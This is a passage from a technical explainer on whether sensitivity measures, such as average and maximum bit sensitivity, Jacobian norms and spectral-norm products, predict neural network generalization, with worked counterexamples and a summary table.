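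Both estimates concern the worst case, because the slope at training images is a maximum over images and directions. The comparison favours slopes measured near the data over a loose bound that covers every possible input, but it doesn't show that averages predict generalization better than maxima. Using the steepest slope in a sample also removes the formula's guarantee, because that slope may be lower than the true Lipschitz constant.

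### Cases where the inference fails

A network can memorize exceptions and still have low average sensitivity. Suppose a function of 20 bits returns 1 at 100 scattered inputs, no two of which differ in only one bit, and 0 everywhere else. Its average sensitivity is about 0.004, close to that of a constant function. But its maximum sensitivity is 20, and an exact description has to identify all 100 exceptions. Similarly, an image classifier can memorize a few mislabelled training images without much effect on its mean slope at test images, although Novak and colleagues found a clear increase when all the labels were random.

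A flatter network can also be less accurate. Adversarial training, for example, usually reduces slopes and often reduces accuracy on clean images. This is compatible with the association Novak and colleagues found, because they compared networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. Without that condition, a classifier that ignores its input would rank best by slope, since its slope is zero everywhere, even though its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

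Rescaling all the scores changes their slopes without changing any prediction. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient removes this effect and gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. But removing the scale is not enough to make a measure reliable. In the tests by Chuang and colleagues, the normalized margin predicted generalization better than the raw margin in seven of eight collections with early features, but in only three with deep ones.

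The mean norm of the probability Jacobian depends less on the scale of the scores if the classifier is confident. Suppose a class probability rises evenly from 0 to 1 across a strip 0.01 wide along the boundary. Its slope is 100 inside the strip and zero outside. If 0.05% of test images lie in the strip, the mean slope is 0.05. Doubling the scores roughly halves the width of the strip and the number of images in it but doubles the slope, so the mean stays at about 0.05. The mean therefore mainly reflects how many test images lie close to the boundary, which may be why Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted test accuracy better than that of the scores. The estimate can depend on very few images, since only five images in a test set of 10,000 would lie in this strip.

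A wrong answer can also look stable, because softmax shrinks the slopes of the probabilities whenever the network is nearly certain, correctly or not. In experiments by Novak and colleagues, most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The table summarises which conclusions each measure supports on its own. The rows on the Jacobian norm refer to class probabilities.

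| Measurement | What follows | What does not follow | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low average sensitivity | High-degree terms have little weight, and a random bit flip rarely matters | Every input is stable, or the exact function is simple | Maximum sensitivity and how often each output occurs |
| High average sensitivity | High-degree terms have substantial weight | The function needs a long description | Whether a step-by-step rule computes it, as for parity |
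| Low maximum sensitivity | No input has many decisive bits, and the exact polynomial has a low degree | The network has learned the right function | Accuracy on new, noise-free inputs |
| High maximum sensitivity | At least one input has many decisive bits | Such inputs are common | The sensitivity at each input, or at a large sample |
| Low mean Jacobian norm at test images | Small perturbations change the probabilities little at most test images | The predictions are right, or no error is nearby | Accuracy, score margins and adversarial distance |
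| High mean Jacobian norm at test images | The probabilities are steep at some test images | They are steep at most images | The spread of the norm across images |
| Low product of spectral norms | The scores change slowly everywhere | The margins are large, or the accuracy is high | The margin divided by the product |
| High product of spectral norms | The simplest upper bound on the slope is high | The network is steep anywhere, or generalizes badly | Slopes at real images and tighter upper bounds |
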